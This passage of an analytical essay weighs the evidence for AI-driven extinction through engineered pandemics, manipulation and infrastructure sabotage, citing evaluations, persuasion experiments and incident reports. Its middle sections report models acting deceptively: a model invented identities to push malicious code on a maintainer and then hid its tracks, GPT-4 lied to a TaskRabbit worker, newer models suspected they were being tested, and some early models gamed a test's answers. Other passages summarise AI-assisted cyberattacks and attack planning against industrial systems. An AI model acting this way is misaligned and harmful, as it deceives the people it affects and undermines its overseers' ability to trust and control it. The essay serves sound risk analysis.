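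Even for novices, it is hard to know whether the trial overstates or understates the risk. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to acquire materials or connect the tasks into one project, so a real attempt would be harder. On the other hand, they had only four hours of training in using AI, and their models are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

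### Designing something new

Everything so far could be true of an AI that only helped people copy an existing disease. Extinction would probably require a worse disease, so the third claim matters more for this route than the second.

Specialized AI tools already help scientists predict the shapes of proteins and design new ones. Anthropic used a puzzle from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics to test whether a general model could do comparable work. Dyno had given the puzzle to 57 people since 2018, most of them potential hires at the leading edge of the field. The model gets some genetic sequences and a score for each, without being told what the scores measure. It has to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that score as high as possible. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 beat the 90th-percentile person at prediction, and that one of its eight attempts beat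 the best person.

OpenAI's results are less alarming. The company used four tests based on laboratory measurements to see whether GPT-6 Astra might help an expert create a dangerous new threat. In one test, OpenAI gave the model the effects of about half of several hundred small changes on the function of a harmless human protein and had it predict the rest. The model scored 0.40 out of a possible 1, below OpenAI's threshold for concern of 0.60. It also fell short of the thresholds on the other three tests. But OpenAI acknowledges that such thresholds are difficult to set, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

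(Tests like these can also go wrong in odd ways. OpenAI retired an older one partly because some early versions of the model had worked out how many right answers each question had. The name of a variable in the test's software contained the phrase "single_true".)

Good performance on scored tasks doesn't show that a model can choose which problems to solve. In Anthropic's exercises with specialists, the biologists' median rating of Mythos 5.1 was 2 out of 4, meaning that it saves an expert time and fills gaps in neighboring fields. Nobody rated it as highly as a world-leading expert. It rarely produced new ideas, it tended to produce the same design however people prompted it, and some of its figures turned out to be guesses. Its answers also dismissed practical obstacles until people challenged it. Anthropic concluded that the model couldn't replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded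 team would need to develop a new weapon.

An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1 System Card*, agreed but noted that this conclusion depends on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts. The reviewers estimated that the people who attempted the sequence puzzle had 2 to 10 times the model's resources, so the model might have done better with more. They were also troubled that Anthropic hadn't disclosed any independent check of this part of its assessment. These are fair complaints. As of late 2026, the evidence on the third claim is that AI is very good at some narrow design problems but still poor at running a research program, though that weakness could change quickly.

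### Would defenses fail?

Anyone using AI to engineer a plague would have to get past several defenses, starting with the AI companies' own safeguards. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development*, 2026). In *Anthropic report* (2026), the physician Céline Gounder counted five such cases, stressed that Anthropic had acted voluntarily, and described gaps in federal rules and in the screening of DNA orders. These cases don't show how many others companies fail to catch.

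Safeguards also interfere with ordinary research. Anthropic cut Claude Fable 5's blocking of biology requests by about 85 percent because the model was stopping too much harmless work. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, noted that the model still blocked virology and other work with obvious potential for misuse.

All of this is aimed at dangerous users. If the AI itself were the danger, filtering what it tells users might not help at all, but screening DNA orders would still be an obstacle. Anthropic has tested whether its models can design orders that would get past screening and still work. Mythos 5.1 met every criterion for only one of ten targets, and Anthropic plans to drop the test because it doubts a high score means much.

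In 2003, health authorities stopped SARS within months by finding and isolating infected people, without a vaccine. They failed to contain Covid-19, but companies had vaccines ready within a year of scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence. A skeptic can reasonably say that humanity has never been better at responding to outbreaks. A proponent can reply that millions of people died of Covid-19 anyway, and that an intelligent enemy would plan around the measures that worked before.

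AI will help defenders too. In one of Anthropic's exercises, five small teams, each with a biologist and someone skilled at using AI, had 16 hours to plan a defense against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' plans from those of biologists who worked in other areas. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. But no team worked without it, so the exercise can't show how much of the success was due to AI.

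The fourth claim is very hard to test as a whole. Exercises can measure how fast people detect an unfamiliar outbreak or get a treatment to patients. If these times keep falling, that counts against the claim. But defenses that work against one disease may not work against several at once, and nobody can rehearse a response to an opponent far more capable than the people running the exercise.

### From mass death to extinction

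The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics in the next century at 1 in 30. Ord worried partly that as biotechnology spreads, a few of the people who gain access to it may want to kill everybody. Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, argued that Ord hadn't made the case for such a high number. The fossil record suggests that disease has rarely driven mammals extinct. Ord described risky research, state weapons programs and the spread of biotechnology, but in Thorstad's view didn't explain how any of them would lead to an existential catastrophe with that probability. Thorstad also said that most experts doubt anyone can use this technology to engineer radically new and catastrophic pathogens.

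Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum made some good replies to the essay. A weapons program using 1985 science is a poor guide to what one could do in 2085, although masks and vaccines will have improved too. Another reader thought Thorstad had overstated the agreement among experts, since the evidence came from only a few groups, two of which shared a researcher. Ord's figure covers every permanent catastrophe, including a collapse from which civilization never recovers, while some of Thorstad's arguments are only about extinction.

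The fossil record also seems like weak evidence about a deliberate attack, because natural diseases aren't designed to kill every host and tend to run out of hosts to infect before they do. But I think Thorstad is right that the proponent has to supply the argument, since by RAND's arithmetic a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave hundreds of thousands alive. A proponent who shows that an AI could cause the worst pandemic in history has established that it could cause mass death, but still has to explain what would happen to people on remote islands.

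In a 2022 tournament, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated the risks from AI, nuclear weapons and biology. Both groups thought biology was the least likely of the three to cause a catastrophe or extinction, according to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*. I don't put much weight on this, because only 14 of the experts specialized in biological risk, the tournament came before most of the progress described here, and it isn't obvious where a forecaster would have counted a plague released by an AI. Forecasters also did badly at predicting the laboratory trial, although in that case they overestimated how much AI would help.

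### A result that would count against the route

It isn't hard to think of results that would make each claim less likely.

| Claim | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| AI knows the science | Leading models do no better than non-specialists on new questions that nobody has published |
| AI help lets novices do the work | A much larger laboratory trial, with current models, rules out even a modest improvement |
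| AI can design something worse | Models keep falling short on unpublished laboratory data as they improve at other things |
| Defenses fail | In surprise exercises, authorities repeatedly detect and contain an unfamiliar outbreak in time |
| The result is extinction | Isolated communities survive in realistic models of even the worst outbreaks |

The first of these has already turned out largely in the proponents' favor. The second would be expensive but possible. If 6.6 percent of people succeed without AI, a trial would need about 350 people in each group to have a 90 percent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, or more than four times as many as took part in 2025.

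Two companies have come close to committing in advance to accept a test result. When Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards in 2025, its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company could relax them if further tests showed that Opus 4 didn't need them. OpenAI treats Astra as able to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and says that laboratory studies may change this conclusion. Neither company gave a numerical threshold for changing its assessment. Both statements also concern product safeguards, which a company could drop without changing its mind about extinction.

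Among people worried about extinction itself, Noah Smith has probably come closest to saying what evidence would reassure him. He says he would worry less if someone showed that engineering a virus deadly enough to cause extinction will always be extremely hard. Yudkowsky has little reason to say something similar, because even if every claim in the table failed, he could return to his argument about molecular machines.

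For a misaligned AI, the most useful test would be to give an AI a harmless biological project, with no novices involved, and see whether it could complete it by hiring contractors or operating an automated laboratory, without a person directing the science. OpenAI's highest level of biological concern partly covers this, since a model would reach it by completing the full engineering cycle without human intervention. But in the four tests OpenAI used to decide that Astra falls below that level, the model only has to make predictions from data.

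## Testing the manipulation route

An AI that wanted to release a virus would need people to do the laboratory work, unless it had robots that could do it alone. Most other ways of causing a catastrophe also need people, if only to sign for a delivery or let a stranger into a building. Manipulation therefore matters mainly because it would let an AI without a body get people to do physical tasks for it. Even Yudkowsky's nanotechnology story needs an unwitting human helper, and persuasion was one of RAND's four requirements for extinction. If AI turned out to be bad at manipulation, the other routes would mostly be unavailable until robots improved.

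Humans have used each other this way. In 2017 two women killed Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, by wiping a nerve agent on his face at an airport. Both said they thought they were filming a television prank. But the plot killed only one man, and the police arrested both women within days. To help cause extinction, an AI would have to do something like this on a much larger scale and keep it secret for longer.

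It helps to separate three claims, each stronger than the one before:

1. AI can change the opinions that people state.
2. AI can get people to act.
3. AI can get many people to do costly or harmful things without anyone finding out in time.

There is good evidence that AI can change opinions and some evidence that it can get people to act. A catastrophe would usually require people to help secretly and make sacrifices, as in the last claim, though the "many" in that claim might mean a dozen people for a plague and thousands for a coup.

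### Changing opinions

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults discuss politics with one of 19 AI models. In each conversation, the model argued for a set position on one of 707 issues, and people rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. Models instructed to offer facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 points for models instructed only to be as persuasive as possible. Models that made more checkable claims persuaded people more, by about 0.3 points per claim. A month after conversations with one of the models, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect remained.

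The same month, *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reported similar experiments on elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. According to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025), the American experiment had more than 2,000 participants, and about six minutes with an AI that favored Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her. That is a larger effect than a typical video advertisement has. But the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so Nature Asia (2025) cautioned that the effect might not carry over to a real campaign.

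AI can also persuade people more effectively than experts can. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. The AI models still moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The AI remained more persuasive even after most of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching with a tool that let them practice against it and see what it would have said in their place.

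The AI lost its advantage only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a debater. Normally it produced about 294 words in under a second, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. So its main strength seems to be that it can make many claims very quickly. That is less alarming than superhuman insight into people's weaknesses, but false claims were associated with about as much persuasion as true ones, and people mostly couldn't tell when their partner was making things up.

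Most of the effect wore off. In September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the conversations, the researchers asked 2,782 of the participants for their opinions again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An AI trying to control a country by changing its citizens' minds would have to keep talking to them. It would also have to get their attention, whereas the researchers paid people to take part in conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. Participants also gave up nothing by changing a survey answer, so these experiments are far from showing that AI could get anyone to do something harmful.

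### Getting people to act

An AI that is good at changing opinions is not necessarily good at getting people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models try to get 14,779 adults in the UK to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, using their own names and email addresses. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures, and the correlation between the two effects was close to zero.

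Most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause. Very few people support human extinction, but an AI pursuing it wouldn't have to tell its helpers what they were helping with. It could look for people who already wanted to do something that happened to be useful to it.

AI also did well at raising money. In the debating team's last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI, talking to a professional canvasser, or chatting about something neutral. Those who talked to the AI gave 21 pence more than the neutral group, and those who talked to a canvasser gave 7 pence more. Neither effect was detectable about four and a half months later, when the researchers offered a new £1 bonus. But fading matters less for actions than for opinions, because an AI that needed someone to do a single task wouldn't need its influence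 to last beyond that.

Still, a petition signature and a pound are very small things to ask for, and neither has to be kept secret. An early case of an AI recruiting a helper also involved a small request. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, outside testers had it ask a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve one of the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 falsely replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. But the testers operated the website for the model, and the worker had little reason to care who was asking.

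An AI that paid its helpers, as Karnofsky imagined, would often not need to lie to them, because millions of people already do tedious or dangerous work for employers whose plans they know little about.

Some chatbot users have done far more drastic things than sign a petition. Families have sued OpenAI over the suicides of relatives who had confided in ChatGPT, alleging that it encouraged the suicides. Other people became so attached to GPT-4o that they protested when OpenAI withdrew it in 2025, and the company brought it back for paying customers within days. These cases are important because the relationships lasted for weeks or months, which no experiment on petitions can reproduce. But it is hard to know what these people would have done without the chatbot, since a service with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are already in crisis. The harm was also scattered, and relatives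 and journalists noticed it. Nothing suggests that the chatbots were directing their users toward a common goal.

### An attack that nobody asked for

In all of the persuasion experiments, the AI was told to persuade someone. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, saw something different in July 2026, during a hacking exercise in which a model had to find protected data on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 instead tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, whose code anyone can inspect and propose changes to.

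The model looked up the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposed change, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused the change. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it thought that several cases had come close and that avoiding harm had depended on people being vigilant.

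The conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. In some runs an error in the instructions led the model to believe that it couldn't solve the exercise without going beyond its limits, and nobody had told it not to deceive outsiders. But the error doesn't fully explain the misbehavior, because the model also misbehaved in some runs where it had what it needed. AISI found unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations in 10 of 122 runs across seven models. One involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other nine were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

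The incident is fairly weak evidence about AI's ability to manipulate people, because the manipulation failed. The target was a software maintainer, who has more reason than most people to be suspicious of strangers offering code. The incident is better evidence about willingness. Barnett and his colleagues at Mechanize doubted that AI systems would have the motive to harm people, but in this incident a model tried to deceive and attack strangers without anyone telling it to. However, it did so to complete its assigned task, which is very different from having its own plan against humanity.

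The behavior also didn't stay hidden for long. It began on July 25, and on July 28 AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. One agent had left messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. This gives some support to Karnofsky, whose critics doubted that separate copies of an AI would cooperate, although these copies left their messages where anyone could read them.

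### Replaying the attack

During the attack, Mythos 5 had stated in its reasoning that the people it was targeting were simulated. Perhaps it would have stopped if it had been shown that they were real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI by replaying the incident with a simulated internet, so that nobody could be harmed. They restarted the model just before it submitted the code and edited its notes on its earlier work to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise.

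With 16 of these edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even though it usually said that an attack would harm a real person when the researchers asked it separately. They then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the notes, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Järviniemi and colleagues think this was a kind of motivated reasoning, because the model's clearly bad arguments always supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, but a human who uses such assistants would have the same file.

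The researchers also built 100 simulated scenarios to see how common the behavior was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of its runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32 percent. The other six models tried in 8 percent or fewer, and two of them never did. Anthropic's newer models tried this much less often than Mythos 5, and Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3 percent of its runs.

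That could mean that Anthropic has largely fixed the problem, but the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2 percent of its runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues said they couldn't confidently attribute it to better alignment. Astra's result is hard to interpret for a related reason. In 89 percent of its runs, it stated that its tool results were fabricated, so it may have attacked because it thought no real people were involved.

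This result complicates the unfalsifiability charge. A skeptic can say that a model behaved badly in a simulation because it detected that nothing was real, and a pessimist can say that a model behaved well because it detected that somebody was watching. Both explanations are sometimes right, so researchers need tests that a model can't distinguish from ordinary work.

### The limits on human persuaders

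A skeptic might reply that persuasion has always been hard. Political campaigns spend heavily on advertising that changes few votes. People have limited attention and settled views, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that AI doesn't obviously remove either limit. If the most skilled human manipulators have never talked a large part of humanity into destroying itself, it isn't clear why a cleverer manipulator would succeed.

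Proponents usually answer that an AI could talk to millions of people at once and tailor its words to each of them. So far, there is little evidence that tailoring adds much. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models personal information about the people they were talking to, such as their age, party, and reasons for holding an opinion. This increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average and never by more than 1 point. An AI assistant that has read someone's messages for years would know far more, so the result counts mainly against the idea that a little personal data makes an AI irresistible.

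Using more computing power to train the models didn't help much either. Each tenfold increase added about 1.6 points, so a thousandfold increase would add about 4.8 points if the trend continued. Specialized training can add more. A superintelligence also might not follow the trend, but a proponent who says this can't also use the trend as evidence of what a superintelligence could do.

Scale is the stronger part of the reply, because an AI that needs only a few helpers can find them even if nearly everyone refuses. But people who refuse can report the AI. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an AI approaches a million people and 1 in 10,000 agrees to help, which gives it 100 helpers. If 1 in 1,000 of the others reports the approach, there will also be about 1,000 reports. An AI could avoid this by approaching only the people most likely to agree. The persuasion experiments can't show how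 well it would choose those people, because the researchers assigned people to conversations at random.

The helpers also have to keep quiet. If each has an independent 2 percent chance of giving the plan away, the chance that all of them stay silent is about 13 percent for 100 helpers and less than one in 100 million for 1,000. These figures assume that the helpers know there is something to reveal. If the AI had divided the work so that each part looked ordinary, each helper's chance of giving the plan away might be 0.01 percent, and a group of 1,000 would stay silent about 90 percent of the time. The Soviet biological weapons program shows that a very large group can keep a secret, but the Soviet state could imprison anyone who talked.

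### A conspiracy to do something harmless

Researchers could test the claim about secret helpers without endangering anyone. Many companies already send their staff fake scam emails to see who falls for them. In a more ambitious version, employees of a large organization would agree that surprise tests might happen during the coming year. An AI would then have three months to get 20 of them to carry out a harmless project that broke a rule they all knew, such as moving sealed, empty boxes into a storeroom without the required signature. The organization's security staff would not know when the test was happening. A separate team would watch everything and stop the test if anyone became distressed. Skilled human con artists would attempt the same task for comparison.

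Proponents and skeptics might agree beforehand to count the AI as having failed if someone raised the alarm before the last box was in place. One failure would prove little. If the AI failed 20 times out of 20, its true chance of success could still be as high as 14 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Getting that limit below 5 percent would take 59 straight failures. The result would also apply only to the model tested, so researchers would have to repeat the exercise as AI improved.

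The boxes would be a fair test of whether an AI can deceive people into helping it, because people who don't know they are doing harm behave as they would if there were none, but they would not be a good test of whether it could get people to do harm knowingly. In the 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram had an experimenter order volunteers to give a stranger what they believed were severe electric shocks. About two thirds obeyed to the end when the experimenter was in the room, but only about a fifth did when he gave his orders by telephone. That is mildly reassuring about an AI that can't be in the room, though a fifth is still a lot of people. An ethics board today would probably not allow anyone to repeat the original experiment with an AI giving the orders.

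Real cases could also provide evidence. Police and technology companies already investigate frauds and covert influence campaigns, and they could record how many people each one recruited, what those people did, and how long it ran before anyone noticed. If AI can do what the strongest claim requires, AI-run operations should become larger and last longer as the models improve. If they stay small and brief for years while the models get much better, the claim becomes less likely. The records would omit undiscovered operations, so investigators should pay particular attention to those discovered long after they began.

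## Testing the infrastructure-sabotage route

An AI that couldn't recruit helpers might still do a lot of damage through machines. Computers run many of the pumps, valves and switches that people depend on, and a hacker who controls the computers can often control the equipment.

Human hackers have been sabotaging infrastructure for well over a decade.

| Attack | Who was affected | For how long | How service returned |
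|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz, Iran, about 2009–10 (Stuxnet) | A uranium plant, which lost about 1,000 centrifuges | Months, on and off | Iran replaced the centrifuges |
| Western Ukraine, 2015 | About 225,000 electricity customers | Up to six hours | Crews drove to substations and switched the power on by hand |
| Kyiv, 2016 | Part of the city | About an hour | Engineers restored the power by hand |
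| Colonial Pipeline, US, 2021 | Drivers along the East Coast | About six days | The company restarted the pipeline, which it had shut as a precaution |
| Braham, Minnesota, 2026 | A town of about 1,700 people | About two hours | Workers restarted the water plant while the town drew on its water tower |

These attackers may have been holding back, since criminals want a ransom and states fear retaliation. But Russia has been trying hard to black out Ukraine since 2022, and it has done most of the damage with missiles and drones. If its hackers could have kept the power off for months, Russia presumably wouldn't have used so many missiles on the grid.

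The attack on Braham was part of a wave of attacks that officials suspect came from Iran. Stengle and Tucker (2026), in *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town’s water plant*, reported that hackers targeted more than 30 water systems in Minnesota in two days. According to ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*, Braham's tower usually holds two days of drinking water, and workers had the plant running again in 90 minutes. Two New Jersey utilities could no longer monitor their automated systems, switched to manual operation and reported no disruption, according to ABC13 Houston's *NJ water utilities hit by cyberattacks with suspected link to Iran* (2026). But the trade publication MeriTalk reported that, according to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the attacks had led to boil-water notices and forced some utilities into sustained manual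 operation.

CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* indicates how widely the attacks spread, and SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) gives the first federal count. One hundred is about one in 1,500 of the more than 150,000 water and wastewater systems in the United States. Even so, Rob Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, told McLaughlin (2026), in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, that he couldn't recall another time when hackers had disrupted so many targets at once.

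To get from attacks like these to a catastrophe caused by AI, a proponent has to defend five claims:

1. AI can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems.
2. AI can carry out a whole break-in.
3. AI can reach the control systems that run physical equipment.
4. The outages can last, and can spread across countries.
5. The result can kill people on a global scale.

### AI as a hacker

The first claim is true. One of AISI's tests has models break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of data. No model could complete the expert-level versions before April 2025. A year later, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview completed them 73 percent of the time.

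A real attack involves many steps in a row, so AISI also built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI tested a newer version in May, and it succeeded in 6 of 10. These samples are small, and a model with a true success rate of 45 percent could easily produce either result.

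The simulated network had no defenders, the model started with access to it, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI said it couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target. But progress is fast. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI's estimates fit with findings from METR, a research group that measures the length of software tasks AI can complete. That length has been doubling about every 4.2 months, or growing sevenfold a year.

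The best evidence from a real attack is about a year old. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A few of the break-ins succeeded. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing what it found.

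The remaining 10 to 20 percent is what matters for a misaligned AI. People chose the targets, approved each escalation, and tricked Claude into believing it was helping with defensive tests. A misaligned AI wouldn't need anyone to trick it or give it permission, and in the AISI incident of July 2026 a model attacked outsiders without being asked. But the operators also had to check Claude's work, because it exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up. For example, it claimed to have passwords that didn't work. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, though models have improved a lot since then.

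The group was stealing information, which is easier to do quietly than shutting off a city's water. Anthropic could also see what Claude was doing and ban the accounts. But no company would be watching a copy of an AI running on stolen or rented computers.

### From office computers to pumps

AISI's other simulated network, "Cooling Tower", involves a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but it got stuck on the ordinary office computers, so the failure was weak evidence about its ability to attack machinery. In May the newer version completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so.

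The security company Frenos tested planning instead. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reported that Frenos gave ten unnamed models information about industrial targets and asked them to plan the steps of an attack without carrying it out. Three models produced a successful plan in roughly 90 percent of attempts. The rate was 18 to 32 percent for three others that Frenos also considered to be at the frontier, and 36 percent for the best foreign model that anyone can download. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) described a separate report in which Claude helped develop attack strategies against equipment that water utilities use.

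Good plans can fail in practice, as the novices in the biology laboratory found. The comparison is imperfect, because a hacking AI can carry out much of its plan itself instead of teaching a person to do it. But industrial equipment is often old and particular to one site, which could still make the plan fail. The equipment can also be so sensitive that even a failed attack disrupts it, so an AI wouldn't need to be very skilled to cause trouble.

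Attackers are already using AI outside the laboratory. In August 2026, the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) that hackers were using AI-written code against industrial controllers in the United States. The agencies thought the hackers were probably preparing to cause disruption later. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, at George Mason University, described the activity as mostly reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destruction. Sabin's *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (2026) linked the type of device targeted to the attacks on water systems, so AI may have contributed to some of those outages, though the agencies didn't say that it had.

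Experts told Sabin that AI was saving hackers time and sparing them much of the expertise they used to need, but wasn't fundamentally changing how they break in. This helps human attackers, but an AI has reached industrial controls by itself only in simulations, and only some of the time.

### Why the lights come back on

The fourth claim has much less support. Very large blackouts happen, usually by accident, and tend to be short. In April 2025 nearly all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power, and almost everyone had it back by the next morning. In 2003 about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power, most of them for less than two days. Grids are designed to disconnect equipment before it breaks, so crews can usually restart the existing equipment.

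Smaller failures may not affect the public. Sabin relayed a report in *The Telegraph* that Iran-backed hackers had caused a four-day shutdown at a British power plant. The shutdown did not affect the country's wider supply because other plants kept running.

Manual operation helps too. Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association told McLaughlin that he had kept internet-connected controls out of his system because securing them would cost too much. A hacker in another country can't operate a valve that only turns by hand. But manual operation needs people who know the plant, and some towns have very few. Cavendish, Vermont, has two operators for its water and wastewater.

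Differences between systems also limit how widely an attack can do damage. Stuxnet infected roughly 100,000 computers in many countries, but it did hardly any physical damage outside Natanz because its makers had built it for that plant's equipment. Human hackers have to study each target, which takes time.

A proponent can reply that an AI could study thousands of plants at once. "AI doesn't have the problem with patience," Harry Thomas of Frenos told Sabin. Many industries also rely on the same aging devices, and shared software can fail everywhere at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide in a few hours, and airlines canceled thousands of flights. Nearly all the computers were working again within two weeks, though no attacker was trying to stop the repairs.

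An intelligent attacker could break into many systems, wait, and attack them all on the same day, when crews couldn't borrow help from their neighbors. US officials say that a Chinese-linked group known as Volt Typhoon has been hiding in American infrastructure for years, possibly to prepare for a war over Taiwan. The attacker could also cut the power again each time crews restored it, or damage equipment that takes a year or more to replace, as Stuxnet shows that software can wreck machinery. The short outages of the past are therefore weaker evidence against the claim than they look, though nobody has shown that hackers could keep even one country's power off for a month.

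### From blackout to extinction

Puerto Rico is a useful guide to what a long outage does. In 2017 Hurricane Maria destroyed much of the island's grid, and some people waited about eleven months for electricity. Researchers commissioned by the government estimated about 2,975 extra deaths in the months after the storm, in a population of roughly 3.3 million. The same share of the world's population would be:

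2,975 / 3,300,000 × 8.2 billion ≈ 7.4 million deaths

The storm itself, rather than the blackout, caused some of the deaths in Puerto Rico. But ships and planes also brought food, fuel and generators from places that still had power. If the whole world lost power, there would be no such places, and the death toll could be many times higher.

How much higher is mostly a guess. At a 2008 hearing, a congressman described a novel in which 90 percent of Americans die within a year of losing the grid. William Graham, who chaired a US commission on electromagnetic attacks, said this was in the correct range but acknowledged that nobody had experienced such a loss. If Graham was right and the same happened everywhere, about 820 million people would still be alive after a year.

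Roughly 700 million people have no electricity at home. They would suffer when imported food, medicine and fertilizer stopped arriving, but many already grow food and fetch water without machines an AI could switch off. Sabotage could plausibly cause mass death or the collapse of many societies, but by itself it is very unlikely to kill everyone.

Sabotaging infrastructure could also disable the AI itself, since it runs on electricity. Data centers have backup generators, but these need regular fuel deliveries, and many data centers also need water for cooling. Jake Braun, a former White House cybersecurity official, told McLaughlin that by attacking water systems Iran was showing it could cut off the data centers behind advanced AI. An AI could spare the grid around its own computers, but then people nearby would have power too, and everyone else would have a good idea of where the computers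 were. The AI would also still need maintainers.

### Sabotage as support for something else

Proponents can reply that sabotage doesn't have to kill everyone if it weakens people's resistance to a plague or a takeover. States already think about sabotage this way. Volt Typhoon's access would be useful in an invasion, and the mayor of Braham, an Air Force reservist, said attacks on infrastructure are meant to cause panic and distract a government from what the attacker is doing elsewhere.

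Something close to an infrastructure attack combined with a plague has already happened. In May 2021, during the Covid-19 pandemic, criminals locked the computers of Ireland's public health service. Staff went back to paper, hospitals canceled appointments, and full recovery took about four months, but vaccinations continued. An attack timed and designed to stop them might have been more effective, and nobody was attacking Ireland's power or water at the same time.

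The reply is reasonable, but a supporting attack can't rescue a main attack that wouldn't work. It can also backfire. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a plague has a 2 percent chance of causing extinction, which doubles to 4 percent if sabotage cripples the response. The sabotage works half the time. When it fails, it alerts people early and cuts the plague's chance to 1 percent:

0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 1% = 2.5 percent

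So the sabotage helps, but only slightly. A blackout might even slow the disease by grounding flights and keeping people at home.

Sabotage seems better suited to taking control. An AI that could switch off a region's power, and switch it back on when people obeyed, could threaten them without destroying its own power supply. Governments would have to give in or operate without the affected computers. Their choice would depend on how much they can still do by hand, which they can find out in advance.

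### Defenders have the same tools

An AI that finds a weakness can help somebody fix it. Anthropic's investigators used Claude to analyze the data from the espionage campaign, and AISI expects the same skills to bring large improvements in defense. With military research funding, researchers at Vanderbilt University are working with Braun and his partners to train AI agents that defend water systems in real time.

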